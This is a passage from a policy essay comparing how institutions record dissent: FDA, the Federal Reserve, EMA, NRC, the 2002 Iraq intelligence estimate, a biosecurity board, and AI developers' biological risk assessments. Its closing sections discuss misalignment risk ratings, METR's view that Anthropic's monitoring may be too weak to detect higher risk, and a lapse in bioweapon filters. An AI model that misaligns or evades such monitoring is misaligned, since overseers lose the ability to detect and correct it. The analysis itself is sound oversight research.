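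There is also little evidence on whether publication restrains supervisors. Woodcock, Marks and Prasad all explained in writing why they overruled their staff, but FDA rules already require officials to record how they resolve disagreements. Marks overruled his reviewers on Elevidys again in 2024, a year after the first dispute became public.

### The Federal Reserve discovers its transcripts

The best natural experiment comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. When every seat is filled, seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), who work in Washington, and 12 presidents of regional reserve banks join its discussions. Only 12 of these 19 people vote at any one meeting.

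Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members thought the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they expected publication.

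The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." He also predicted that members would start settling matters one-on-one before the meetings.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested whether the prospect of publication discouraged disagreement at the Fed. It recorded whether each member openly disagreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate at meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members were less likely to disagree after 1993, even when the analysis adjusted for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. A 2004 version of the paper found the same for opinions about the likely direction of future policy.

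Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give counts from the same dataset. They include only voting members and leave out 1993:

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with Greenspan | 48 (14.8%) | 27 (8.4%) |
| Of these, by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Of these, by bank presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Votes against his proposal | 35 (10.8%) | 13 (4.1%) |

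The votes make these numbers harder to interpret. The Fed had always published votes, so publishing the transcripts shouldn't have affected them. Yet votes against Greenspan fell by 6.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.3-point fall in spoken disagreements. Perhaps members had come to agree with him more. Meade and Stasavage's statistical model showed no effect on votes, but given the raw counts, that result seems to depend heavily on the model's adjustments. The comparison is also rough, because a member could accept the interest rate but vote against the wording about future policy.

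The dataset has needed one large correction. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) originally reported that voting members openly disagreed with Greenspan's proposed rate 28% of the time, but Meade later changed the figure to 11.8%. The counts in the table are consistent with the corrected figure.

### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues analyzed the transcripts' language with software that sorts words into topics. They compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after, for the 19 members serving at the time of the change.

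They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members presented their views of the economy, which they had usually prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

After 1993, the Fed's policy discussion became less interactive. The average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke 30% more words. Some of this change may have had other causes, since the economy also changed and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts.

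Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans. Outsiders know less about newcomers' ability, so newcomers should care more about making a good impression. A recession or a change in editing should affect both groups, so it mostly drops out of the comparison. The table shows how newcomers' behavior changed compared with that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993:

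| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's usual topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Predicted chance of not voicing dissent | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers used more data and raised a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared better. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions and spoke more like everyone else.

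The evidence that newcomers dissented less is weaker than the evidence that they participated less. The change in predicted dissent is small, and when Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent, newcomers didn't differ significantly from veterans. The topic result is also weaker in the policy discussion, where only one of three similarity measures showed a clear change. To check their results, the researchers repeated the comparison with an invented change in October 1990 and found almost no differences.

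Newcomers also became more influential after 1993, in that the topics they raised better predicted what their colleagues, including Greenspan, discussed later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. This is encouraging, but newcomers' influence on discussion doesn't guarantee good decisions.

### Where the arguments went

Swank and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement moved to informal meetings before the committee met. Governors could easily meet in Washington, and their spoken disagreements fell by 71%, compared with 29% for the bank presidents. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that the governors' own meeting the day before was a more genuine exchange than the committee's. This fits Greenspan's prediction, though Meyer arrived too late to compare these meetings with those before 1993.

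Fed committee members also deferred to the chair before they knew about the transcripts. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) assembled transcripts from 1966 to 1990 in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*. UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes widespread disagreement within the committee and attributes its united front to internal dynamics, especially the chair's unusual power.

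Advice may improve even when disagreement falls. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) studied 347 meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee from 1970 to 2008. Once members expected publication, disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among bank presidents. They also estimated that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, but less accurate in booms. According to their model, members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their usual preference for high or low interest rates.

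This estimate depends on a model of what the right policy was, so it is much less certain than a count of disagreements. Still, some dissent comes from habit or bias, and a committee may lose little when members stop voicing it.

### Why a review memo differs from a transcript

An FDA dissent is usually a signed analysis of data that the reviewer has studied for months. The FDA publishes the final version but keeps drafts private, so reviewers can test half-formed ideas on colleagues without having them published. A review is therefore more like the Fed's economic discussion than its policy discussion, and publication seems to have encouraged preparation for the economic discussion.

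The FDA's internal meetings are more like the policy discussion, and integrated reviews make them more important. Reviewers may hear the signing official's opinion before writing down their own, so they could conform to it whether or not the FDA publishes anything.

A Fed member can skip a question without anyone noticing, but an FDA statistician who writes a separate review has to make some recommendation. That should make it harder for the statistician to conform, though they can still choose milder words.

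FDA reviewers are also less famous than Fed members. This probably weakens both the good and bad effects of publicity, except when a drug attracts a lot of attention. But reviewers may see their words online a month after approval, whereas Fed members see theirs published after five years.

The FDA's own files might allow a better test, because they show what reviewers wrote and not just how they felt about their managers. The health department's inspector general could count how often staff recorded disagreements before and after the 2007 law, and compare drugs whose packages the FDA must publish automatically with drugs under the three-request rule. Any effect might be hard to detect because the agency was already publishing many reviews before the law.

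### Delay, names and written dissent

The Fed results suggest that delaying publication does little to reassure people who worry about their reputations. Newcomers seem to have changed their behavior even though the transcripts wouldn't be published for five years, perhaps because they expected their careers to last much longer.

Delaying publication is more useful against pressure while a decision is pending, because it can keep a reviewer's objections from angry investors or patient groups until the decision is made. But it also prevents outsiders from using those objections in time. Aducanumab's advisory committee was able to use the statisticians' criticisms because it read them before voting.

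The effect of naming speakers is harder to determine. The Fed had published short accounts of its meetings since 1936 without saying who said what. The transcripts added both names and a nearly complete record of the discussion, so these studies can't separate the two effects. Removing names might reduce conformity, but it would also reduce the reward for good preparation, because outsiders couldn't credit anyone for it.

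Removing a reviewer's name from a published FDA memo could protect them from harassment by strangers, but not from their managers, who know which statistician worked on the drug. The sponsor might know too. The case for always naming the officials who overrule the staff is stronger, because they made the decision and should have to defend it.

Formal dissent captures only some of the disagreement in a committee. Iaryczower and colleagues report that 22% of the recommendations Fed members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. If the FDA recorded only formal objections, it would probably miss many of its disagreements too. Publishing transcripts of every meeting could capture more of them, but staff might respond by discussing their disagreements outside those meetings.

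It would be better for each reviewer to write down a recommendation before hearing what senior officials want. Greenspan instead announced his proposal before the other members gave their policy views, and Woodcock did much the same with eteplirsen. Reviewers who later changed their minds could add a dated note explaining why. Readers could then see whether a reviewer had found a mistake in the analysis or had come to agree with a superior after a meeting.

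## Recorded dissent in European drug review, nuclear regulation, intelligence and biosecurity

The FDA can usually publish a reviewer's dissent once it has removed the sponsor's confidential information. Some other bodies review material that could expose an intelligence source or help someone build a weapon, so they have more reason to keep the whole argument private. The European Union's drug committee publishes its members' dissents under their names, while the US nuclear regulator lets managers decide what to release. Before the Iraq war, the CIA left dissents out of a public paper. In 2012, a complaint by a member of a US biosecurity board became public only through a leak.

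### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates new drugs for the European Union, and the European Commission makes the final decision. The EMA's recommendations come from its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which has one member from each EU country and up to five additional experts. Under the EMA's *Rules of Procedure* (2024), the committee tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't.

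A member of the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) human medicines committee who disagrees with its opinion must explain why in writing. The committee names the member in the opinion and attaches the reasons, so the European Commission can read them before it decides. The EMA later publishes the reasons with its other documents on the drug. Members from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can't vote, but the committee attaches their dissents too.

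This rule also applies when the committee recommends refusing a drug, so a member who wanted to approve it gets their reasons published, which rarely happens at the FDA. The dissenters can even be a majority of those voting, because a positive opinion needs the votes of more than half of all eligible members, present or not. With 32 eligible members, a vote of 16 to 8 in favor of a drug would produce a negative opinion, and presumably the 16 would attach their reasons.

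Committee members are probably also freer to object than FDA reviewers, because their governments appoint them for three years and must not give them instructions that conflict with their duties. An FDA statistician who opposes an approval may be contradicting their own boss.

However, only committee members may attach a dissent. The member who leads an evaluation, called the rapporteur, picks a team of experts to help. If a statistician on that team thinks a trial failed but the rapporteur disagrees, these rules don't entitle the statistician to attach a separate view. A second member, the co-rapporteur, writes a critique or a separate full report, which helps but doesn't reveal disagreements within the teams.

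There doesn't seem to be a European count of dissents like the one by MacGregor and colleagues. Someone could compile one from the committee's published minutes, such as the European Medicines Agency's *Minutes CHMP meeting 10-13 November 2025* (2025), though these leave out confidential material. It is also unclear how often a dissent changes a decision. A dissent might help most when a company asks the committee to re-examine a refusal. The committee then appoints a new rapporteur, who can use only the data available the first time and could draw on the argument of a member who has already studied them.

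### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Its employees can file a "nonconcurrence" if they object to a draft document they are reviewing. If the agency has already adopted a position, employees and contractors can challenge it by filing a "differing professional opinion."

The NRC's directive on nonconcurrences (2020) requires staff to send an employee's nonconcurrence form to everyone who has to agree to the document. Colleagues who have already agreed can then change their minds. A manager above the person signing the document must consider the objection, normally before the document is signed. If the document goes to the commissioners, the form goes with it. These rules are stronger than the FDA regulation on the administrative file, which makes sure that a dissent is kept but not that anyone reads it.

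A differing professional opinion goes to a panel of NRC experts who were not involved in the issue, and the dissenter can suggest panel members. A senior official then decides. Employees can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some offices, to the commissioners, but contractors can't. The NRC's (2023) directive also lets a manager file on behalf of someone who wants to stay anonymous to everyone else.

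While an NRC dissent case is open, only people who need the documents can see them. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years after the case closes. If the dissenter wants the file made public, managers review it and decide what to release, and the dissenter can ask for their name to be removed. The official who ruled on a differing professional opinion also has the final say on releasing it. This is a conflict of interest, because the official may be deciding whether the public can read a good argument against their own ruling.

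Anyone can still request the file under the Freedom of Information Act. According to NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010), the agency released an October 2008 opinion this way in April 2010. In its *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, the NRC had once planned to publish every such opinion along with its final response.

The procedures also cover secret material. A dissenter can include classified information or details of a plant's defenses against attack, as long as they mark and handle the document properly. The NRC stores such files in a separate system if necessary, and makes a redacted copy if it decides to release part of one. The commissioners' assistants get a summary of a differing professional opinion even when the NRC releases none of it to the public.

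One weakness of the nonconcurrence process is that if the employee eventually agrees to the document, the NRC removes any sign of the objection from it. But the agency keeps the nonconcurrence form, so an investigator could still find out what the employee objected to and what changed.

The NRC also once asked a special panel to review all the differing opinions filed since the last such review in 1994 and identify employees whose objections had contributed significantly to public safety. The FDA could usefully review its disputed approvals in the same way.

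### Faster disputes at the NRC in 2026

In March 2026 the NRC revised both procedures to make them faster. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), nonconcurrences had taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, but each case can cause a long delay.

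The NRC now scores each dispute for its importance to safety and spends more effort on the important ones. Staff assigned to a dispute also work on nothing else until they finish. This second change seems clearly good, since many delays came from adding disputes to people's normal work. The scoring is riskier, because people often dissent because they think their colleagues are underestimating a danger, and a low initial score could prejudge the dispute. The NRC tried the new process on two nonconcurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days, but Nuclear News mentions no trial with a differing professional opinion.

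NRC staff did disclose a nonconcurrence to the commissioners this year. Their paper proposing changes to reactor inspections included the fact that someone had objected to their handling of the rules for deciding whether a problem is more than minor, so the commissioners knew about the objection when they voted. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the commissioners approved the inspection changes on 25 March and told the staff to revise the screening rules to make them more efficient.

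In a September letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked for every nonconcurrence and differing professional opinion about the agency's current reforms, along with the managers' replies. The reforms affect 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, far too many for two legislators to check themselves, but they could use the staff's objections to decide where to look first.

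### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

A National Intelligence Estimate is supposed to be the most authoritative judgment of all the US intelligence agencies on a subject. An agency that disagrees can have its view printed in the text under its own name.

In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies concluded that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, saying that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case." The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace quotes this dissent in its later comparison of the estimate's claims with the dissents. Much of the disagreement was about aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but the State Department's bureau thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The Energy Department,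 which had the government's main expertise on centrifuges, also doubted that the tubes were for the nuclear program.

Congress received the classified estimate on the evening of 1 October, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. Three days later, the CIA released a public white paper because members wanted something they could cite in the debate over authorizing war. Congress voted to authorize it the following week. Any member could have read the dissents in the classified version, but few read all 92 pages.

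In the white paper, the CIA acknowledged the dispute about the tubes but attributed the doubts only to "some" specialists. Readers couldn't tell that these included the government's centrifuge experts, from the department that knew the most about the subject, so they could easily have given the doubts too little weight.

The White House released much of the estimate, including the State Department's dissent, on 18 July 2003, four months after the invasion. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee published a 511-page report on the prewar intelligence, with a section comparing the classified and public versions. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the committee found the CIA's public version had omitted important dissents, overstated what the agency knew about Iraq's alleged stockpiles, and in one case added threatening language that wasn't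 in the classified text. The senators concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public."

At first the public couldn't read all of that criticism either. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents, noted that the discussion of the missing dissents was blacked out while the CIA, which had left them out, reviewed the discussion for release.

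The classified estimate was also badly wrong, despite its dissents. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the Senate committee found that the estimate's judgments on Iraq's weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by," the underlying intelligence. The State Department's bureau was right about the nuclear program, but the agencies broadly agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and investigators found no stockpiles after the war. A record of dissent can't reveal a mistake that all the experts make, but it still helps investigators afterward, along with the rest of the file. The presidential WMD Commission reviewed thousands of pages of documents and interviewed hundreds of officials to explain how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

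### The 2012 vote on bird flu research

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that could be misused. In December 2011 it recommended against publishing the full text of two papers about bird flu viruses that researchers had made more transmissible between mammals.

In February 2012, the World Health Organization held a meeting on the research, where participants saw unpublished data and the researchers clarified their work. The researchers then revised the papers. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both projects, asked the NSABB to reconsider. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March to review the new versions (NSABB, 2012). It voted unanimously to support full publication of one paper and 12–6 for publication of the other, according to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*.

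Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted no, wrote to Amy Patterson, an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and to the other board members. He complained that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred," as quoted in Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Someone leaked the letter to journalists, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reported on it on 13 April. Osterholm ran the center that publishes CIDRAP News, so its coverage wasn't independent, though it included NIH's reply.

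The health secretary still accepted the board's advice a week after the leak, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. In early May, CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) described Patterson's point-by-point reply, in which she said that some of Osterholm's claims were based on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Because the session was closed, outsiders couldn't easily judge who was right.

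The leak may also have been risky. In its published recommendation, the board said that some additional information should stay out of the second paper. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* noted that that information sounded like data Osterholm had mentioned in his letter. Officials had no chance to check the leaked letter for information hazards before journalists had it, as they could have done before releasing a dissent themselves.

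### Publishing a dissent without the evidence

The procedures differ most in who controls publication:

| Procedure | Who may dissent | Form | Who sees it at once | What the public sees later | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA committee | Committee members | Signed reasons attached to the opinion | The committee and the Commission | Names and reasons | Effect on decisions unclear |
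| NRC nonconcurrence | Employees reviewing a draft | Standard form | Everyone who must agree to the document | The form, if the dissenter asks and managers agree | Commissioners knew of an objection before a 2026 vote |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | Standard form, answered by a panel and an official | People who need to know | The file, on the same terms | A 2008 opinion came out in 2010 after a records request |
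| Intelligence estimate | Agencies | Statement in the classified text | Senior officials and Congress | In 2003, much of the estimate, with dissents | The Senate found that the 2002 public paper misled readers |
| Biosecurity board | Board members | Vote; Osterholm also wrote a letter | Other members and NIH | The vote count; the letter leaked | The government followed the majority |

The need to protect secret evidence is a poor reason to hide that experts disagreed. In the 2002 white paper, the CIA could have written that the State and Energy departments doubted the tubes were for centrifuges, without revealing how anyone had learned about the tubes. The White House published the dissent nine months later, which suggests that much of it could have been released earlier.

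Who writes the public version also matters, because readers who can't see the evidence can't correct a misleading summary. Dissenters in European drug review write their own reasons. If publishing those reasons would reveal too much, the dissenter could at least approve the sentence describing their view. Someone other than the official who ruled against the dissenter should decide whether to release more.

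It is harder to decide where to record complaints about procedure. The FDA keeps personnel complaints out of the drug's file, and the NRC tells staff to send allegations of misconduct to its inspector general. This separation helps keep scientific disputes civil, but Osterholm's main complaint was about how officials ran the meeting. When the data are secret, the agenda and speaker list may be among the few things outsiders can judge for themselves, and officials can usually publish both without helping anyone misuse the research.

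## How AI developers and governments record biological risk assessments

AI developers assess the biological risks of their own systems and publish the company's conclusion and some of the evidence, but rarely what each assessor thought. Government institutes test some of the same systems and publish less about biology. New laws require developers to disclose more, but don't require anyone to record who disagreed.

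### From tests to a rating

Assessors of AI biological risk usually ask whether a model could help people with basic scientific training make a known weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for each. The lower threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

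The cheapest tests are benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can grade. Some test textbook knowledge, and others test whether a model can identify what went wrong in an experiment. Epoch AI, a research group, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, though these shares may have changed since. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but a high score doesn't show that a novice with the model could do the laboratory work. Developers also run other tests, but Epoch AI found that they published too little detail for outsiders to interpret the results.

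In trials with human participants, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. Suppose ten people use a model to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure, and ten others use only the internet. Six people in the first group succeed, and three in the second. One assessor could say that the model doubled the success rate. Another could reply that a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 37% of the time even if the model made no difference. The company would still have to choose a rating, even though both assessors were right.

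In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge whether its advice would help an attacker. This can reveal problems a benchmark misses, but it depends on the opinions of a few people. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic seems to have used fewer than ten experts in some of these exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

A test can also understate a model's ability if the model has too few resources. In one design task for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours, and gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens (small pieces of text). The model might have done better with more time or tokens.

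Assessors can also disagree about how much the need for laboratory skill protects us. Someone with perfect instructions may still fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier and create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses. This single case shows that a determined amateur can overcome the barrier, but it does not show how often that happens, and biology may be harder than chemistry.

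Because the evidence is uncertain, companies often choose safeguards without deciding whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic described its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary decision." According to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that its model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions anyway.

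Anthropic thought a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the lower threshold. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card (the developer's published safety document), reports that Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible." Such a rating combines judgments about what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The safeguards include software filters that block dangerous conversations, limits on who can bypass the filters, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. An assessor could therefore agree that the model is dangerous but dispute the rating because they think the filters are too easy to evade.

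### Who writes the assessment and who decides

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering biological and other catastrophic risks. Its own experts assess the risks and write the draft. The company then asks other staff for criticism, especially of weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consults some outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy, receive the report with this feedback and make the final decision.

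They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

Sending the feedback to the board is a good rule, because the board can then see objections that executives rejected. But Anthropic doesn't require the feedback to be signed, answered or published. Anthropic can also use it to improve the draft, so outside readers of the final report can't tell whether an objection was accepted or never made. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, so a dissenter should still have well-informed colleagues to talk to.

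Anthropic's staff can also report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. However, this process is for noncompliance, so a biologist who thinks the company followed every step but still reached the wrong rating has no breach to report.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence and the safeguards. According to OpenAI, the group can recommend approving a release, doing more tests or strengthening the safeguards, and its leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two ratings, High and Critical. A High rating for biology requires security controls and, if OpenAI releases the model to outsiders, safeguards against misuse. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't describe the capability tests in detail, so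 outsiders have to look for the details in the system cards.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, uses "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. If a model reaches one, the company writes a case for why its safeguards are adequate, and an internal governance body must accept the case before general release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
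| Version described | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Who writes | In-house experts | In-house safety teams | In-house teams |
| Who reviews | Other staff, usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance body |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance body |
| Who else can intervene | Board and trust must approve in one situation | Board can reverse a decision | Not spelled out |
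| Written disagreement | Internal feedback goes to the board and trust | Company documents the group's reasoning | No specific duty |
| What the public gets | Risk Reports and system cards | System cards | Model cards and safety reports |

None of the three frameworks gives an individual assessor the right, which FDA reviewers have, to put a signed dissent in a permanent file.

### A moved threshold and a corrected rating

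Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a change to the higher biological threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors develop new weapons. The new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said its models may give relevant threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

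So the models might have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic says it revised the definition in May to track the threat more closely. This may be right, because "significantly help" is vague and a model could save an expert a lot of time without making a new weapon possible. But biologists at the company could reasonably have disagreed about the change, and the public has no way to know whether any did.

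The August report also corrected an earlier mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody could find the problem by checking the usual records.

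Anthropic later had another Claude model search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse. The company now says the risk in February was "low," whereas in its February report it had said "very low."

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, which lets readers compare the two ratings. But readers still can't tell whether anyone had asked about the contractor platforms before February. If nobody had, the company needs to search more widely for gaps, but if a manager dismissed someone's concern, it needs to handle objections better.

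### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover AI assistance with biological weapons. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws fall on the largest developers. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

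| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the risk assessment | Similar, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Confidential reports | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Serious incidents within 72 hours | A detailed model report to the EU's AI Office, normally before release; serious incidents |
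| Records | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Unredacted versions, for at least five years | Documentation, for at least ten years |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle these risks, and an anonymous internal channel | Mainly the state's general labor law | No retaliation, and yearly reminders to staff of the company's policy |

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. OpenAI still bases its internal decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

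These rules should make it harder for a developer to release a powerful model without publishing any assessment. But a developer could comply with them and keep no record of who opposed the model's biological risk rating. The EU code encourages companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk, but doesn't require them to record the challenges. California's five-year rule applies to the unredacted version of a published document, which might never include a biologist's critical comment on a draft.

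California's whistleblower protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. An employee who thinks a risk rated "very low" should have been rated "low" may not qualify. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so an employee who goes to a journalist can't count on it.

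SB 53 could discourage written dissent. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a memo by an in-house biologist who rejected the published rating might become evidence against the company. Lawyers could then advise staff to raise doubts in meetings instead of in writing. But executives who know such a memo exists also have good reason to take it seriously before they publish.

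### Tests by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, with the developers' cooperation. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), AISI uses these tests to warn that developers and governments are losing some of their ability to oversee AI agents. Although the paper isn't about biology, it shows that a government institute can publish unwelcome findings based on privileged access to models.

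AISI has published biological results too, mostly as trends across many models. Such trends reveal less to an attacker than details about one model, but they are also less useful for checking a particular company's rating. In late 2024, AISI and its US counterpart issued joint reports, which included biological tests, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since published evaluations of Chinese models.

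The institutes publish these findings as their own. Readers can compare them with a developer's conclusions but can't see whether the government's testers disagreed among themselves.

### METR's published disagreements

The best published examples of disagreement come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They concern other risks, not biology.

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. METR published its view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training,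 and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers relied partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check the examples, but knowing how they affected the reviewers' judgment is much more useful than seeing only a blacked-out paragraph.

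Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Their access was limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report.

METR has since had much better access. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions,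 state that evidence had been redacted, and list the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Readers would miss this useful partial dissent if they saw only "METR agrees that risk was low."

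METR was more critical of the equivalent section in the February report. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and said that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Publishing both reviews let readers see what METR thought before and after the planned changes.

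Other outside evaluations give the developer more influence over the wording. METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final version for the system card. METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers can't see any edits Anthropic made.

Biology gets less of this scrutiny. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report has significant redactions. A model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering a required review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any section, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not done so. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has published a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. But Anthropic disclosed no outside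 assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological risks before release, although it had given outsiders early access to test for other dangers.

### The search for internal dissent

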